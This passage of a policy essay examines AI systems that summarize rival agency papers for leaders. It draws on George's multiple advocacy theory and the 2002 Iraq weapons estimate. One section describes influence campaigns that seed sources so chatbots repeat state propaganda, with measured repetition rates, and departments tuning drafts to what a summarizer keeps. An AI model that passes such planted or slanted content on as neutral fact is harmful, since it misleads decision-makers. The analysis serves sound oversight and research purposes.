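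The easiest way to combine the reports is with odds, which start at 1 to 1. For each independent source, the leader multiplies the odds by how many times more likely its report would be if the building were a weapons site than if it were not. The source behind A and C contributes 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and B's denial contributes 0.2/0.8, or 1/4. The odds become 7 to 12, a probability of about 37%, so the leader does not act.

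To save space, a summarizer might write that "two of three agencies assess that the building is a weapons site". The sentence is true, but it could lead the reader to treat A and C as independent and multiply the odds by 7/3 twice, once for each agency. The probability is then about 58%, and the leader acts. If the briefing also leaves out B's better record and the reader assumes that all three agencies are right 70% of the time, the estimate rises to 70%.

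| How the reader treats the three reports | Odds of a weapons site | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C as one source, B as more reliable | 7/3 × 1/4 = 7/12 | 37% | Do not act |
| All three as independent, B as more reliable | 7/3 × 7/3 × 1/4 = 49/36 | 58% | Act |
| All three as independent and equally reliable | 7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7 = 7/3 | 70% | Act |

Over many cases like this, a leader who combines the reports correctly will side with B whenever the agencies disagree, and will be right 80% of the time. A leader who counts the shared source twice will always side with A and C, and will be right 70% of the time. The decision doesn't change at every threshold, though. A leader who insisted on 80% certainty would not act on any of the three readings, and one willing to act at 20% would act on all of them.

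The missing information would fit in half a sentence. Since A and C always agree, a reader who knew about their shared source and the two accuracy rates could work out from "two of three" which agencies had said what, and would arrive at 37%. An AI system that processes every page may spot a shared source that a tired official would miss, but only if the papers identify it. If A and C describe the same informant differently to protect him, neither the system nor a leader who read all three papers would find out. In George's scheme, B's representative could at least ask the other two, in front of the leader, where their information came from.

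### Who gains the influence

A head of government is unlikely to set up the summarizer herself. Somebody else will choose the model, write its instructions and decide which papers it summarizes. In a small office, the same person may do all three.

Models handle the same material differently, so the choice of model affects the result. At an event of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, Joseph Bodnar of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue described his tests of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek on questions about the war in Ukraine. FDD's *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools* (2026), the event transcript, does not specify the versions. About one query in five returned a citation of Russian state media. ChatGPT did worst. Gemini did well and often warned users to consult reputable sources. DeepSeek's answers varied enormously, and some relied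 on Russian propaganda alone. The chatbots used the web to answer questions rather than summarizing a fixed set of papers, so the ranking may not apply to briefings.

The wording of the instruction also matters. Bodnar's team asked neutral, biased and malicious versions of the questions, and the more biased the wording, the larger the share of answers that cited Russian state media. Few officials would write requests as crude as the malicious versions, but a request to summarize "the threat" already differs from a request to summarize "the disagreement about the threat".

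Control over inputs is the simplest of the three powers, because a paper that never reaches the system has a coverage of zero. In the weapons example, leaving out B's paper raises the correct estimate from 37% to 70%, and a reader who counts A and C as separate evidence would get 84%. The omission might be unintentional, since B's paper could miss a deadline or be classified too highly for the system to handle.

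Departments have reason to compete for these powers, and they will do so on unequal terms. In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) describe a workshop where technology and regional experts considered a hypothetical Chinese blockade of Taiwan. They argue that AI aids would not be neutral among the State Department, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. A system reflects its developers' assumptions, even if unintentionally, so the department that builds and owns it could gain influence over decisions. The departments with the most money are likely to build the most capable systems, which could give Defense more influence in a crisis.

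Their argument is based on a hypothetical system rather than a measured effect, and that system recommended courses of action instead of summarizing other people's views. American policy has since moved towards buying models from several vendors, which makes it less likely that Defense alone will own the best one. But Defense could still write the instructions for a commercial model that everyone uses.

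The workshop also gave a reason to expect less re-centralization. When the organizers offered the experts an AI assistant, they didn't trust it automatically. They immediately wanted to know how it worked, and they compared its advice with that of the people in the room. A leader who distrusts a briefing gives less influence to whoever controls it. But Chivvis and Kavanagh also warn that excessive confidence in a system could pull a group towards its view, and one participant likened its presence to having Henry Kissinger at the table. A summarizer may be harder to resist than an adviser. The experts could check the assistant's recommendation against their own judgment, but a leader who learns the State Department's view only from the briefing has nothing to check it against.

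Advocates can also gain influence by learning what the summarizer tends to keep. Departments have always written with the reader in mind, and AI makes this easier. A department with access to the same model can privately run its draft through it, see which claims the summary keeps, and revise. This could improve the papers, since a department would have a reason to put its main caveat near the top. But if the summarizer keeps confident claims more often than qualified ones, the department also has a reason to remove qualifications before it submits the paper. Comparing the briefing with the paper would not reveal the change, because the qualifications would be missing from both. Large departments would have more staff for this work than small ones, which brings back George's problem of unequal resources.

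A summarizer might also favour text that resembles its own output. A department that drafted with the same model would then get more space than an analyst who made the same argument in her own prose. For policy papers this is a conjecture. A researcher could test it by having a summarizer process the same rival papers twice, once with an analyst's assessment and once with an AI paraphrase that makes identical claims, and comparing how many of those claims appear in each summary.

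### Manipulation through the sources

People outside government also have reasons to influence what AI systems repeat. In June 2026 Bloomberg reviewed 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under sanctions, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation*. The documents described a plan to "create an alternative information ecosystem" that search engines and AI systems would treat as reliable. If the plan worked, an AI system could present a Russian account of the war in Ukraine as neutral background. The documents show what the firm intended, but not whether it succeeded.

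Estimates of how often such efforts succeed vary widely. In 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that ten leading chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, together repeated false claims from a pro-Kremlin network about a third of the time. A study published in response that year in the *Misinformation Review* found a rate nearer 5% and little evidence that deliberate manipulation was the cause. Most failures were on topics with few credible sources. The Cipher Brief, which reports both results, notes that the *Misinformation Review* study predates the leaked documents by fourteen months.

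At the FDD event, Leah Siskind, who led the institute's own research, reported a much higher number. Her team asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about the conflicts over Gaza, Taiwan and Ukraine, and 52% of the answers cited state-aligned propaganda sources. But an answer can cite such a source without repeating a falsehood. It may cite Russian state media to report what Moscow claims, which a president might want to know. The range from 5% to a third is therefore more relevant to whether a leader would be misled, and it is wide enough to allow a lot of disagreement.

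Siskind explains her result by the availability of text, without assuming any manipulation. A search engine can rank a newspaper article highly even if it can't read past the paywall, because it only has to provide a link. A language model needs the text itself, and state media provide theirs for free. The model's sources therefore depend partly on availability, whereas an editor would choose them for quality. A government summarizer could develop a similar tilt if it could reach open reports more easily than the most sensitive intelligence.

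A summarizer that can read only the agencies' papers, not the web, avoids most of the direct risk. But a planted story can still get into those papers if analysts used AI tools to search for information. If it reached agencies A and C separately, the briefing would present it as agreement between them. Crises make this more likely because the facts are new and there is little credible reporting on them yet.

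### Human gatekeepers already have this power

Defenders of AI summarizers can reply that someone has always controlled what leaders read. Kissinger's staff reviewed the alternatives for Nixon, Bundy slanted some of his memoranda to Johnson, and in 2002 officials condensed a divided assessment of Iraq's weapons. The theory also supports them, since March and Simon were writing about people in organizations and Kamenica and Gentzkow's example is a human prosecutor. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, which builds on Simon's work, groups AI models with markets and bureaucracies as systems that make a complex reality manageable by simplifying it.

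The reply is correct but incomplete. Blackwell's result compares the briefing with an ideal reader who has unlimited time, which no president has. The practical alternative to an AI summarizer is usually an overworked official, whose memory may fail in the way Graeber's experiments describe. An AI summarizer could easily do better than that official on a given evening. But it also changes how far one person's choices reach and how easily others can notice them.

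Different officials condense papers for different ministers, but one AI system could write briefings for all of them. Changing one sentence of its instructions would then affect every briefing, including those on subjects that the person making the change had never thought about.

Human drafters also differ. If one routinely buries the State Department's objections, another probably doesn't, and ministers who compare notes may notice the discrepancy. Ministers who all rely on the same AI system would find that their briefings agree and might take this as confirmation, the same mistake made by the leader who counted A and C as two sources. Using several models would help less than it seems if the models share errors. However, a slant that recurs in every briefing is easier to test for.

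The instruction is also a written text that the operator can show to every department. Publishing it would make it harder for a chief of staff to slant a briefing in secret, but he could still openly choose a slanted instruction. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the prosecutor influenced the judge even though the judge knew exactly how the investigation had been designed. Departments would need the right to object to the instruction as well as read it, and someone would need the authority to change it.

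## The case that summarizing is only part of the custodian's job

Even if every department approved the summarizer's instructions and agreed that its briefing was fair, someone would still have to do most of what George asked of the custodian.

### The six tasks

An AI summarizer could help with four of George's six tasks, but it could not complete any of them alone.

| Task | What it requires | Could a summarizer do it? | Why |
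|---|---|---|---|
| Balance the actors' resources | Shifting staff, expertise or access to the leader towards weaker departments | No | Equal space on the page does not give a small department more analysts or a seat in the meeting |
| Strengthen weaker advocates | Helping them build a better case and getting others to take it seriously | Assist | It can find evidence and criticize a draft, but it cannot lend anyone standing |
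| Bring in advisers for unpopular options | Finding a credible person and persuading the leader to listen | No | It can suggest a name, but somebody with standing has to make the invitation |
| Set up new channels of information | Recruiting sources, sending people to look, or ordering an agency to share | Assist | It can monitor public material, but it cannot make an agency hand over a secret report |
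| Arrange independent evaluation | Getting qualified people without a stake to test the options and their premises | Assist | It can find contradictions and unsupported premises, but it may have only the advocates' own papers to work from |
| Watch for malfunctions and correct them | Knowing how advisers behave outside the meeting, and stepping in | Assist with watching | It has only the texts, and it cannot make anyone change course |

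Most of this assistance comes from using the same model for searching, criticizing and drafting, rather than for condensing papers.

A model could probably contribute most to evaluation. George thought a competent analytical staff reporting directly to the executive could restrain both the advocates' partisan analyses and the bargaining among the advocates. A model could do some of that staff's checking overnight. Whether its findings reached the executive directly would depend on who ran it.

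Strengthening a weak advocate is hard because the advocate may lack something other than a good paper. George wanted the members of a presidential task force to have enough influence, competence and persuasive skill, and did not think it was enough for every department to send somebody. A better-drafted memorandum would probably not have got Humphrey a hearing on Vietnam. Meanwhile, the AI "co-workers" that Semafor described will help the CIA, which is already a strong advocate.

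### Malfunctions that leave no trace in the papers

George described nine ways in which the policy process can malfunction. Four of them can leave traces in the papers that departments submit:

- the advocates disagree, but their disagreement does not cover the full range of explanations and options;
- nobody argues for an unpopular option;
- the leader depends on a single channel of information;
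- only a plan's supporters have examined its key assumptions.

A summarizer could look for these by listing the options the papers discuss, tracing each claim to its source and noting who tested which assumption. It would miss some of them, as a tired official would.

The other five malfunctions depend on what people say to each other, or fail to say:

- the leader and the advisers agree too readily on what the problem is and how to respond;
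- the advisers settle their differences without the leader's knowledge and then present a unanimous recommendation;
- the advisers privately agree that the leader must face a difficult decision, but none of them is willing to raise it;
- the leader hears an objection to a favoured course of action but does not ask a qualified group to examine it;
- the leader is impressed by a consensus without finding out how firm it is, how the advisers reached it or whether the evidence justifies it.

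If State, Defense and the CIA all recommend the same policy, they may have reached it independently, or State may have dropped its objection in return for a concession on something else. Their three papers could be the same in either case. A custodian who works in the building might hear about such a deal. A summarizer would report only that all three agree, which would be true but would make the consensus look firmer than it was.

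An operator could give the system more material, such as earlier drafts, emails and minutes. The drafts might show that State's objection disappeared between Tuesday and Thursday. But advisers who knew that a machine was processing their drafts would have good reason to settle their differences by telephone instead of in writing.

### Where the leverage would come from

A custodian who notices a malfunction still needs leverage to get busy and powerful people to act, and Destler objected that George had not shown where that leverage would come from. He saw the same flaw in Nelson Rockefeller's proposal for a "First Secretary of the Government" and in the Herter Committee's plan for an "Executive Under Secretary of State".

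George had pointed to Cutler as a special assistant with a well-defined role. Destler replied that Cutler seemed to have had far less influence than a custodian would need. He also conceded that nobody knew how to measure leverage or predict whether such a role could survive in a bureaucracy. Scholars, himself included, had done little more than list "bargaining advantages". His objection leaves open whether a custodian could work, but anyone who proposes one, human or artificial, has to show that it could.

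Destler's partial answer was that an official who settles issues from the president's point of view would presumably need close contact with the president and would draw much of his leverage from the president's confidence. Later experience supports him. No law establishes the post of national security advisor, as Daalder and Destler point out in *In the Shadow of the Oval Office*, and its holders answer to the president alone. Ronald Reagan's first advisor, Richard Allen, had the title but worked from the White House basement without direct access to the president. A later advisor, Robert McFarlane, lacked the stature to confront the secretaries of State and Defense, George Shultz and Caspar Weinberger. Reagan did not like to choose between the two men. He would say, "They are my friends," and tell his advisor to work it out.

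An AI summarizer would be worse placed than McFarlane because it cannot call in a favour, threaten to resign or catch the president alone after a meeting. Its only leverage is that it writes the briefing, which gives a department that wants the leader to see its argument a reason to cooperate. That reason disappears if the department can reach the leader another way, as powerful departments usually can.

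A president could close the other routes by refusing to read anything that had not gone through the system. Departments would then take the summarizer very seriously, and they would bring their complaints to the person who ran it, who would have the president's confidence and the leverage that comes with it. That person would be the custodian, with the AI system as a tool, and George's rules about what the custodian must not do would apply to that person.

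The leader also has to want advisers to debate. Early in Nixon's presidency, Daalder and Destler write, Kissinger ran a process in which interagency groups drafted long studies of all the realistic options and the senior advisers debated them before Nixon. But Nixon hated leaks and disliked overruling his advisers face to face, and within six months he and Kissinger had abandoned the system. Mitchell, who examined several presidents' advisory systems, observes that prescribing multiple advocacy assumes presidents will adapt to a system that may not fit the way they think. An AI briefing would have suited Nixon very well, because he could have received every department's view without meeting the people who held it. But it would also have removed the debate that George's scheme was meant to protect.

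### When the advisers already agree

Multiple advocacy relies on the advocates to supply the disagreement. In his 1988 thesis, *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian*, Moens tested George's model on Jimmy Carter's first two years in office, which came close to it. He studied four issues: Carter's proposals for deep cuts in nuclear arms, the war in the Horn of Africa, the normalization of relations with China, and the fall of the Shah of Iran.

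Moens found George's basic principles sound but challenged several of the rules. When the advisers did not differ widely, the system did not produce multiple options, and the custodian could then improve the process by joining the debate. Moens also thought George was stricter than necessary about keeping the custodian out of diplomacy and public speaking. In his view, the system broke down under Carter because the custodian disregarded the free flow of information and open participation among the advisers.

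The custodian was Zbigniew Brzezinski, and the Carter years also show the risk in Moens's remedy. Daalder and Destler recount that Brzezinski's views clashed with those of Cyrus Vance, the Secretary of State, and that his opponents increasingly saw him as unfairly tilting the process his way. Trust broke down, and the process stopped working well. Moens wanted the custodian's advice to be an exception. He put the main responsibility on the president, who should appoint advisers with a reasonable range of opinions and insist on hearing about all their debates. Four cases from one administration are too few to settle how often a custodian should speak up, as Moens acknowledged when he called for further studies.

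The finding is awkward for AI summarizers because operators will normally tell them to stay neutral. If three departments submit papers that make the same mistake, a neutral summary will repeat it. To follow Moens, operators would have to instruct the system to add an argument that no department had made.

The operator could, with little technical difficulty, have a model write the best case against the shared recommendation and print it on a separate page, labelled as the machine's work. It would be sensible to use a different system from the one that writes the summary, or at least a separate run with separate instructions, so that departments annoyed by the counterargument would have less reason to distrust the summary too.

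Getting anyone to care about the page is harder. George was sceptical of devil's advocates, people assigned to argue a position. His 1972 article cites James Thomson's account of Vietnam policy, which describes how officials "domesticated" such critics. A machine would be even easier to domesticate, since everybody would know it was arguing on instruction. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's aide, gives another reason in a passage that Destler quotes. A president choosing between conflicting advice is also choosing between advisers, and will pay more attention to the one who must carry out the decision than to a mere "kibitzer". This would put an AI system at a disadvantage on every subject, because it carries out no decisions.

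The page could still be worth printing, because an adviser with private doubts might find an argument in it that she is willing to make in her own name. The leader would then have a real advocate to question.

### Papers that nobody submits

The National Intelligence Council's assessments are supposed to combine the views of all 18 US intelligence agencies. The council is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates those agencies. On November 3, 2026, Banco and Landay reported for Reuters, in *Exclusive-US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*, that the CIA had stopped co-authoring assessments with the council, leaving decision-makers with fewer reports that combined the agencies' views on subjects including Iran.

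A fuller text of the report, The Straits Times' *'Little lily pads'*, dates the change to 2025 and describes the CIA as the council's main author. The CIA kept sharing intelligence with the council and working with it on some reports, but its analysts concentrated on their own assessments. Five current and former officials said none of the council's assessments had focused on the war in Iran.

The agencies dispute this account. A CIA spokesperson said that it "participates fully" in providing assessments through the council and the President's Daily Brief. An ODNI official said that the number of assessments had stayed close to "historic trendlines". In a later version of the story, which Drudge Retort quoted, one intelligence official said that the CIA had begun co-authoring some of the council's assessments again in recent months. Most of the sources on both sides were anonymous, so outsiders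 cannot tell how large the gap was or how much of it remains.

If the agencies will no longer write together, an AI summarizer could combine their separate papers, which for multiple advocacy have some advantages over a negotiated text. But combining finished papers does not reproduce what happens when analysts from two agencies write an assessment together. Each can ask what the other's judgment rests on, and one of them may change her mind. The summarizer would also need both agencies to send their papers. In *Top U.S. spy agencies feud over turf, mission*, an earlier Reuters report from June 2026 published by Japan Today, sources said that the CIA had at one point stopped publishing the council's reports on a distribution service it controls. A US official attributed this to a "processing issue" that lasted a few hours. Whichever account is right, a summarizer connected to that service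 would have been missing the council's view in the meantime.

Analysts can also submit a paper that leaves out what they think, which is harder to notice than a missing paper. Two former officials and one current official told Reuters that some analysts now avoid assessments that conflict with the White House's views because they fear retaliation. The officials did not say which topics the analysts were avoiding.

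Julia Curlee, a former CIA analyst who served on the NSC staff under Biden and Trump, gives a more detailed account in *What They Want to Hear* (2026). She writes that the White House asked the NIC in early 2025 whether Venezuela's government had directed the gang Tren de Aragua to invade the United States. The council concluded that it had not. Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, denounced the finding, and her chief of staff pressed the council's acting chair to "rethink" it. He refused, and Gabbard removed him. An intelligence official told Reuters that ODNI had removed him and a colleague for creating a toxic workplace and for a history of politicizing intelligence, but offered no evidence.

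The FBI dissented from part of that assessment, holding that some Venezuelan officials were giving the gang instructions. It based this on interviews with detained migrants, which the other agencies knew about and did not find credible, according to CSIS's *What’s Normal—and What’s Not—About ODNI’s Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment*. A summarizer could report this disagreement well, because both positions and the reason for the split are in the text. But if the chair's removal convinced analysts to leave an unwelcome judgment out of the next assessment, a summarizer could not report that judgment.

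Curlee admits that she gave way herself. In Baghdad in March 2005, she had prepared a graph that showed attacks rising. A general sat down at her laptop, deleted the graph and told her to print the rest. He was due to speak to the president in an hour, and she printed it. Comparing the president's briefing with the document she printed would not have revealed the deletion.

Her article is an argument by someone with a grievance. She told Reuters that the Trump NSC fired her in 2025 for being transgender. The administration says it is restoring objectivity, and she grants that its review of the 2016 assessment of Russian election interference found real problems. The CIA (2025) wrote that these included a compressed timeline, uneven access to information and the sidelining of the NIC. Both sides therefore agree that sidelining the council is a fault, though they blame different people for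 it.

Self-censorship also predates the present dispute. The Intercept (2024) described a RAND Corporation study based on interviews with nearly a dozen current and former intelligence officials and policymakers. The study found that the agencies tilt their reports to please presidents of either party, mostly through self-censorship, while policymakers most often introduce bias to minimize the appearance of dissent. The sample is small, but the findings suggest that replacing one administration would not solve the problem.

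### Asking for what is missing

Defenders of AI brokerage can reply that a summarizer could also look for what is missing from the papers it receives. It could compare them with a list of departments that ought to have a view, and report that the council has produced nothing on the war. It could flag that an agency has stopped mentioning a risk it used to warn about every quarter. It could list options that no paper discusses, or draft a request for a further assessment. A system that checked for such gaps every time would be more reliable than an official who sometimes forgets to check.

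Requests can work, as the studies that preceded Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons showed, but the departments produced those studies because the president's staff had asked for them. Curlee was the NSC's acting senior director for intelligence programmes when she sent the Venezuela question to the NIC, and the question came from Stephen Miller, the president's homeland security adviser. A summarizer could have drafted the same message, but the NIC would have had no obligation to answer it.

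To make its requests effective, the system would need a right to an answer by a deadline and access to a catalogue of existing assessments, including secret ones. Without the catalogue, it could not tell a missing paper from one it was not cleared to receive. It would also need a guaranteed place in the briefing to tell the leader which departments had not replied, and the operator should not be able to delete that notice. A president could grant all of this in a short order. A reluctant department could still comply by sending two vague paragraphs, in which case a human custodian would telephone the department.

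No such order would protect an analyst who writes an unwelcome answer. To protect such analysts, Curlee suggests that Congress pass laws requiring a written rationale, with any dissents preserved, whenever an agency recalls or substantially revises an assessment. The laws would also give the intelligence agencies' ombudsman, who handles complaints of bias, a direct channel to the congressional oversight committees.

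The power to ask again can also be misused. Curlee counts repeated requests and the choice of questions among the indirect ways of distorting intelligence, and thinks they are probably the hardest to prove because nobody gives an order. A chief of staff who wanted a different answer on Venezuela could have the system return the council's paper ten times, each time with a polite note about a gap in the analysis. To tell a custodian's question from pressure to change the answer, the agencies would need to see every request and who prompted it.

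## How officials condensed a divided assessment: Iraq, 2002

In September 2002, as war with Iraq approached, Senator Richard Durbin asked the American intelligence agencies to produce a joint assessment of Iraq's weapons within three weeks. The National Intelligence Council produced a 90-page National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), its most authoritative kind of paper. Readers with less time or no security clearance got shorter texts: the Key Judgments at the front of the estimate, a one-page summary for President George W. Bush, and a public White Paper. The agencies disagreed about a main piece of evidence, a large order of aluminum tubes, and each text handled the disagreement differently.

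Nobody used AI in this case, so it gives a human baseline for judging an AI summarizer. Most of the texts are now public, and two investigations examined how officials wrote them. The Senate Intelligence Committee, which reported in July 2004, interviewed analysts from every agency that contributed to the nuclear section. The WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, published its *Report to the President of the United States* in 2005. Investigators in Iraq also concluded that the country had not tried to revive its nuclear programme after 1991 and most probably wanted the tubes for rockets.

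### The dispute over the tubes

According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq, U.S. intelligence agencies learned in March 2001 that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of a high-strength aluminum alloy. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) believed that Iraq wanted the tubes as rotors for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas inside the rotor. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center supported this view, saying the tubes were a poor choice for rockets.

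The Energy Department, which has most of the government's nuclear expertise, disagreed. Its laboratory at Oak Ridge found that centrifuges made from the tubes could enrich uranium, but badly. Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 of them to make one bomb a year, and it was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000. No country trying to get the bomb had ever run so many. The department thought Iraq more likely wanted the tubes for its 81-millimetre rockets, and the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) agreed.

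The larger question was whether Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Every participating agency except INR concluded that it was, but the estimate's phrase "most agencies" hid the conflict between their reasons. The CIA and the DIA would not have reached that conclusion without the tubes. The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but thought the rest was enough, including Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and reports that it had sought uranium in Africa. A reader who trusted the Energy Department on the tubes and the CIA on everything else would therefore have agreed with INR, the only agency that rejected the conclusion.

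### One claim in four versions

| Version | Majority view of the tubes | Dissent | Hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full estimate, 90 pages | For centrifuges, with a warning that the first strength test was only a rough guide | Energy and INR both recorded, with more of INR's argument in an annex | "Moderate confidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its programme |
| Key Judgments | "Most agencies" find "compelling evidence" of a revived enrichment effort | Energy's moved into a parenthesis, INR's into a statement at the end with its reasons | "We judge", "we assess" and a list of confidence levels |
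| President's Summary, one page | Related to uranium enrichment | Both agencies named, along with INR's doubts about the whole programme | "More likely" for conventional weapons; "at most" a limited effort |
| White Paper, 26 pages | The intended use, according to "most intelligence specialists" | "Some believe" the tubes are for conventional weapons; no agency named and no reasons | "We judge" and "we assess" dropped, some uses of "probably" kept |

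The one-page President's Summary reported the disagreement better than the White Paper, which was many times longer. *What Bush Was Told About Iraq* (Waas, 2006) reported that Bush received the summary in early October 2002. According to Mother Jones, it said that both INR and the Energy Department's intelligence branch thought the tubes were more likely for conventional weapons. The White Paper named neither agency. An AI summarizer that named both and gave one of their reasons would easily beat the White Paper but might only equal the President's Summary, so "better than a human" is a weak standard unless it specifies which human.

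Even where the dissent survived, its placement caused problems. The *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002) put the Energy Department's view in parentheses after the "compelling evidence", beginning with the department's agreement that the programme is under way. INR's statement comes after several paragraphs on chemical weapons, missiles and terrorism, though a note in the opening paragraph directs readers to it. The statement does at least read like INR's own argument. A dissenting agency may draft its own dissent for an NIE, much as Cutler's rule had allowed in 1953.

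The most badly placed dissent was about uranium. The estimate stated on page 24 that Iraq had begun "vigorously trying to procure" uranium ore. INR considered the reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa "highly dubious", but the estimate put that judgment on page 84, in an annex about the aluminum tubes. The estimate would have passed a test of coverage that checked only whether the dissent appeared somewhere in the document. Some later papers omitted the dissent altogether, including a CIA analysis of Iraq's December 2002 weapons declaration, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*.

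The commission thought the estimate's length made matters worse. The estimate was almost twice as long as usual, which encouraged people to read only the Key Judgments and suggested that plenty of evidence supported them. The commission also objected that the phrase "most agencies believe" can hide that a dissenter knows more about the subject than the majority. One senior intelligence official complained that the FBI's vote counted as much as the Energy Department's.

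The public version, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), shows how much can go missing when a dissent is technically included. INR's paragraph on the tubes in the Key Judgments makes about six points:

- the tubes are central to the case for a revived programme;
- the Energy Department's experts consider them poorly suited to centrifuges;
- they are far more likely to be for rockets;
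- Iraq is seeking a very large number of them;
- the way Iraq tested them does not suggest centrifuges;
- Iraq has made unusually little effort to keep the purchase secret.

The White Paper keeps only the third point, in the vaguer form of "conventional weapons programs". That is about one point in six, although another reader might divide the paragraph differently. INR had argued that the very large number of tubes counted against a nuclear purpose, but the White Paper lists "tens of thousands" of tubes as a matter of "significant concern".

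Some of these cuts have an innocent explanation, because the White Paper was unclassified and details of how Iraq tested the tubes might have exposed a source. The drafters' decision to call the Energy Department "some" is harder to explain that way. An earlier CIA assessment had also referred to the dissenters as "some", while naming the Army centre that agreed with the CIA and describing it as the "national experts on conventional military systems".

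### How "we judge" disappeared

The Key Judgments open with "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes, but the White Paper's opening drops "We judge that". The Key Judgments also state, "We lack specific information on many key aspects" of those programmes. The corresponding passage of the White Paper replaces this admission with only the claim that Baghdad hides large portions of them. A few pages later, the White Paper does say that much specific information is "yet to be uncovered", but it attributes that to Iraqi concealment too.

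Officials told Senate staff that they had removed the "we" phrases "purely for stylistic reasons", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*. They expected the paper to represent the whole government, so a "we" meaning the intelligence agencies seemed out of place. The committee was not satisfied. According to a press report reposted by the Global Policy Forum, a 1998 White Paper had expressed uncertainty without using "we", in phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests".

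Where the Key Judgments say "we assess that Saddam does not yet have nuclear weapons", the 2002 White Paper says that he "probably" does not. It kept the hedge on this reassuring statement but dropped it from several alarming ones. But not every change made the threat sound greater. The White Paper also left out the claim that the tubes were part of "compelling evidence".

The commission traced the White Paper's missing caveats to how it was drafted. The White House had asked for the public paper in May 2002, before anybody had requested the classified estimate. The National Intelligence Council should have derived one from the other, but it worked on both separately and lost caveats when it tried to make them match. The White Paper was therefore not simply a summary of the estimate, and a comparison with an AI system that starts from finished papers has to allow for that.

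The stylistic explanation, if true, is still worrying for anyone designing an AI summarizer. An operator might tell the system to avoid the first person, or to write in short declarative sentences, without meaning to influence a decision. If the system followed the instruction as these drafters did, every briefing would sound more certain than the papers it summarizes. The operator could prevent this by requiring the system to replace each "we judge" with an equally strong hedge, and could then check whether it had.

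### Headlines and repetition

Bush also received the President's Daily Brief, a set of short articles delivered each morning. The WMD Commission saw only a limited selection of the articles on Iraq but criticised them severely. It wrote to Bush that headlines and repetition of questionable data had "overstated the case" that Iraq was rebuilding its weapons programmes. The articles were too brief to convey much uncertainty. Their titles had no room for any, and some were more alarming than the text beneath them.

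Repetition was a separate problem because several articles could rest on the same source. A president who read them week after week could make the same mistake as the leader who counted agencies A and C separately. Officials' questions could add to the repetition. The WMD Commission explained that the answer to a policymaker's question usually went out in the same format as the original article, so one person's interest in a topic could produce many papers and make the topic look more important to everyone else.

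The White House (2005) later defended Bush by quoting the commission's finding that the intelligence in the daily briefs was not "markedly different" from what Congress received in the NIE. But in the same passage, the commission called the briefs "more alarmist and less nuanced". Both can be true, since the same facts made a stronger impression in the briefs than in the NIE.

An AI system that wrote a daily briefing could easily repeat this pattern, and a reviewer who compared each briefing with that day's papers would find nothing wrong. To catch the problem, someone would have to check a month of briefings together. If the system had access to its earlier briefings and the papers identified their sources, it could help by noting that today's report comes from the same source as last Tuesday's.

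### Errors that were already in the analysis

Even a perfect summary of the estimate would have been wrong about Iraq, because the estimate itself was wrong. The tubes exactly matched the dimensions of Iraq's own 81-millimetre rocket. The Energy Department had published those dimensions in August 2001, but the Army centre's rocket analysts did not know them. At least fourteen countries, including Russia and Switzerland, had used the same alloy in rockets. In early September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

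Some analysts had also made their theory almost impossible to disprove. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, these analysts called this a "cover story" and treated it as further evidence of a nuclear purpose. The Senate committee concluded that the information available to the agencies at the time pointed to rockets.

The dispute needed somebody with the authority to make the CIA look up the Italian rocket. George had made the custodian responsible for arranging such checks. The agencies had a suitable body, the Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee, but despite several attempts, it did not meet to discuss the tubes in the weeks before the estimate. An AI summarizer could have detected that one agency gave the rocket's dimensions and another seemed not to know them, but it could not have made the two sets of analysts meet.

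A fuller summary also probably would not have prevented the war. The President's Summary given to Bush noted the dissent on the tubes, but three months later he still presented them as part of a nuclear weapons effort in his State of the Union address. The case for war also relied on the claim that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and the Key Judgments record no dissent from that claim. The commission could not have settled the question, because its mandate did not let it investigate how policymakers used the intelligence.

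### Recovering what the White Paper left out

In July 2003, months after the invasion, the White House released the Key Judgments and other excerpts from the estimate, so the public could see what it had missed. *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document*, an Australian Parliament appendix, reprints the text and highlights every word the White Paper had left out.

The CIA issued another version in June 2004, but the National Security Archive (2006) noted that censors had blacked out almost everything not already public. A fuller text reached the press only in March 2015, in Business Insider's *Here's the full version of the CIA's 2002 intelligence assessment on WMD* (2015). This supports keeping the original papers beside the summary, whether a person or an AI writes it. Keeping them helps historians more than leaders, though, unless somebody compares the two before the decision.

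Investigators could recover INR's dissent because INR had written it down. Two analysts at the Army centre complained that the estimate had suppressed their more cautious view of Iraq's chemical stockpile, but the commission rejected the charge. Their centre had passed up several chances to add a dissent through the DIA, and it published nothing of its own before the war.

The Energy Department's position on Iraq's nuclear programme puzzled other officials even at the time. The department's analyst denied that anyone had pressed the department to agree that Iraq was rebuilding the programme. But he admitted to the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say otherwise. No version of the estimate could have recorded that reluctance, which emerged only because an investigator later asked him.

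## What AI summaries do to disagreement among their sources

Researchers have tested AI summaries of news stories, scientific papers and film reviews and measured losses like those in the Iraq White Paper. Companies replace their models faster than researchers can test them, so results from 2023 and 2024 are out of date. Even the newest models in these experiments date from the spring of 2026.

### Answers that only a few sources give

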